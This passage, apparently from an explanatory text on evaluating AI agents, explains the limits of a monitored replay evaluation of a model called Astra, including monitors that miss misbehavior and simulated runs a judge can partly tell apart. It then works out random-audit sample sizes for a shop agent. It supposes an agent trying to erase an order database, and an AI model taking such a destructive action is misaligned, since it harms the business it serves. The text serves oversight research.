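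That bound is statistically valid, but it covers only the rate of flags in the simulation, and the monitor may miss some misbehavior. A judge comparing Astra's simulated run with the original mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The replay also covers only one turn. It starts from situations that earlier models and their users had reached, so it can't show how a conversation would have gone if Astra had handled it from the start. A bound on a whole policy's value would also need outcomes from the later situations that Astra's own responses would lead to.

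A shop could collect better data by logging every proposal, including those that clerks reject, along with the model version and who approved it. For a random sample of proposals, a clerk would investigate and record the right decision before any money moved. Random selection keeps the agent's confidence and the clerks' habits from biasing the sample, and 400 such checks would give a margin of 0.06 on the share of proposals that are correct. Rare disasters require far more checks. To establish with 95% confidence that the agent would try to erase the order database in fewer than one case in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 randomly chosen cases with no such attempt.
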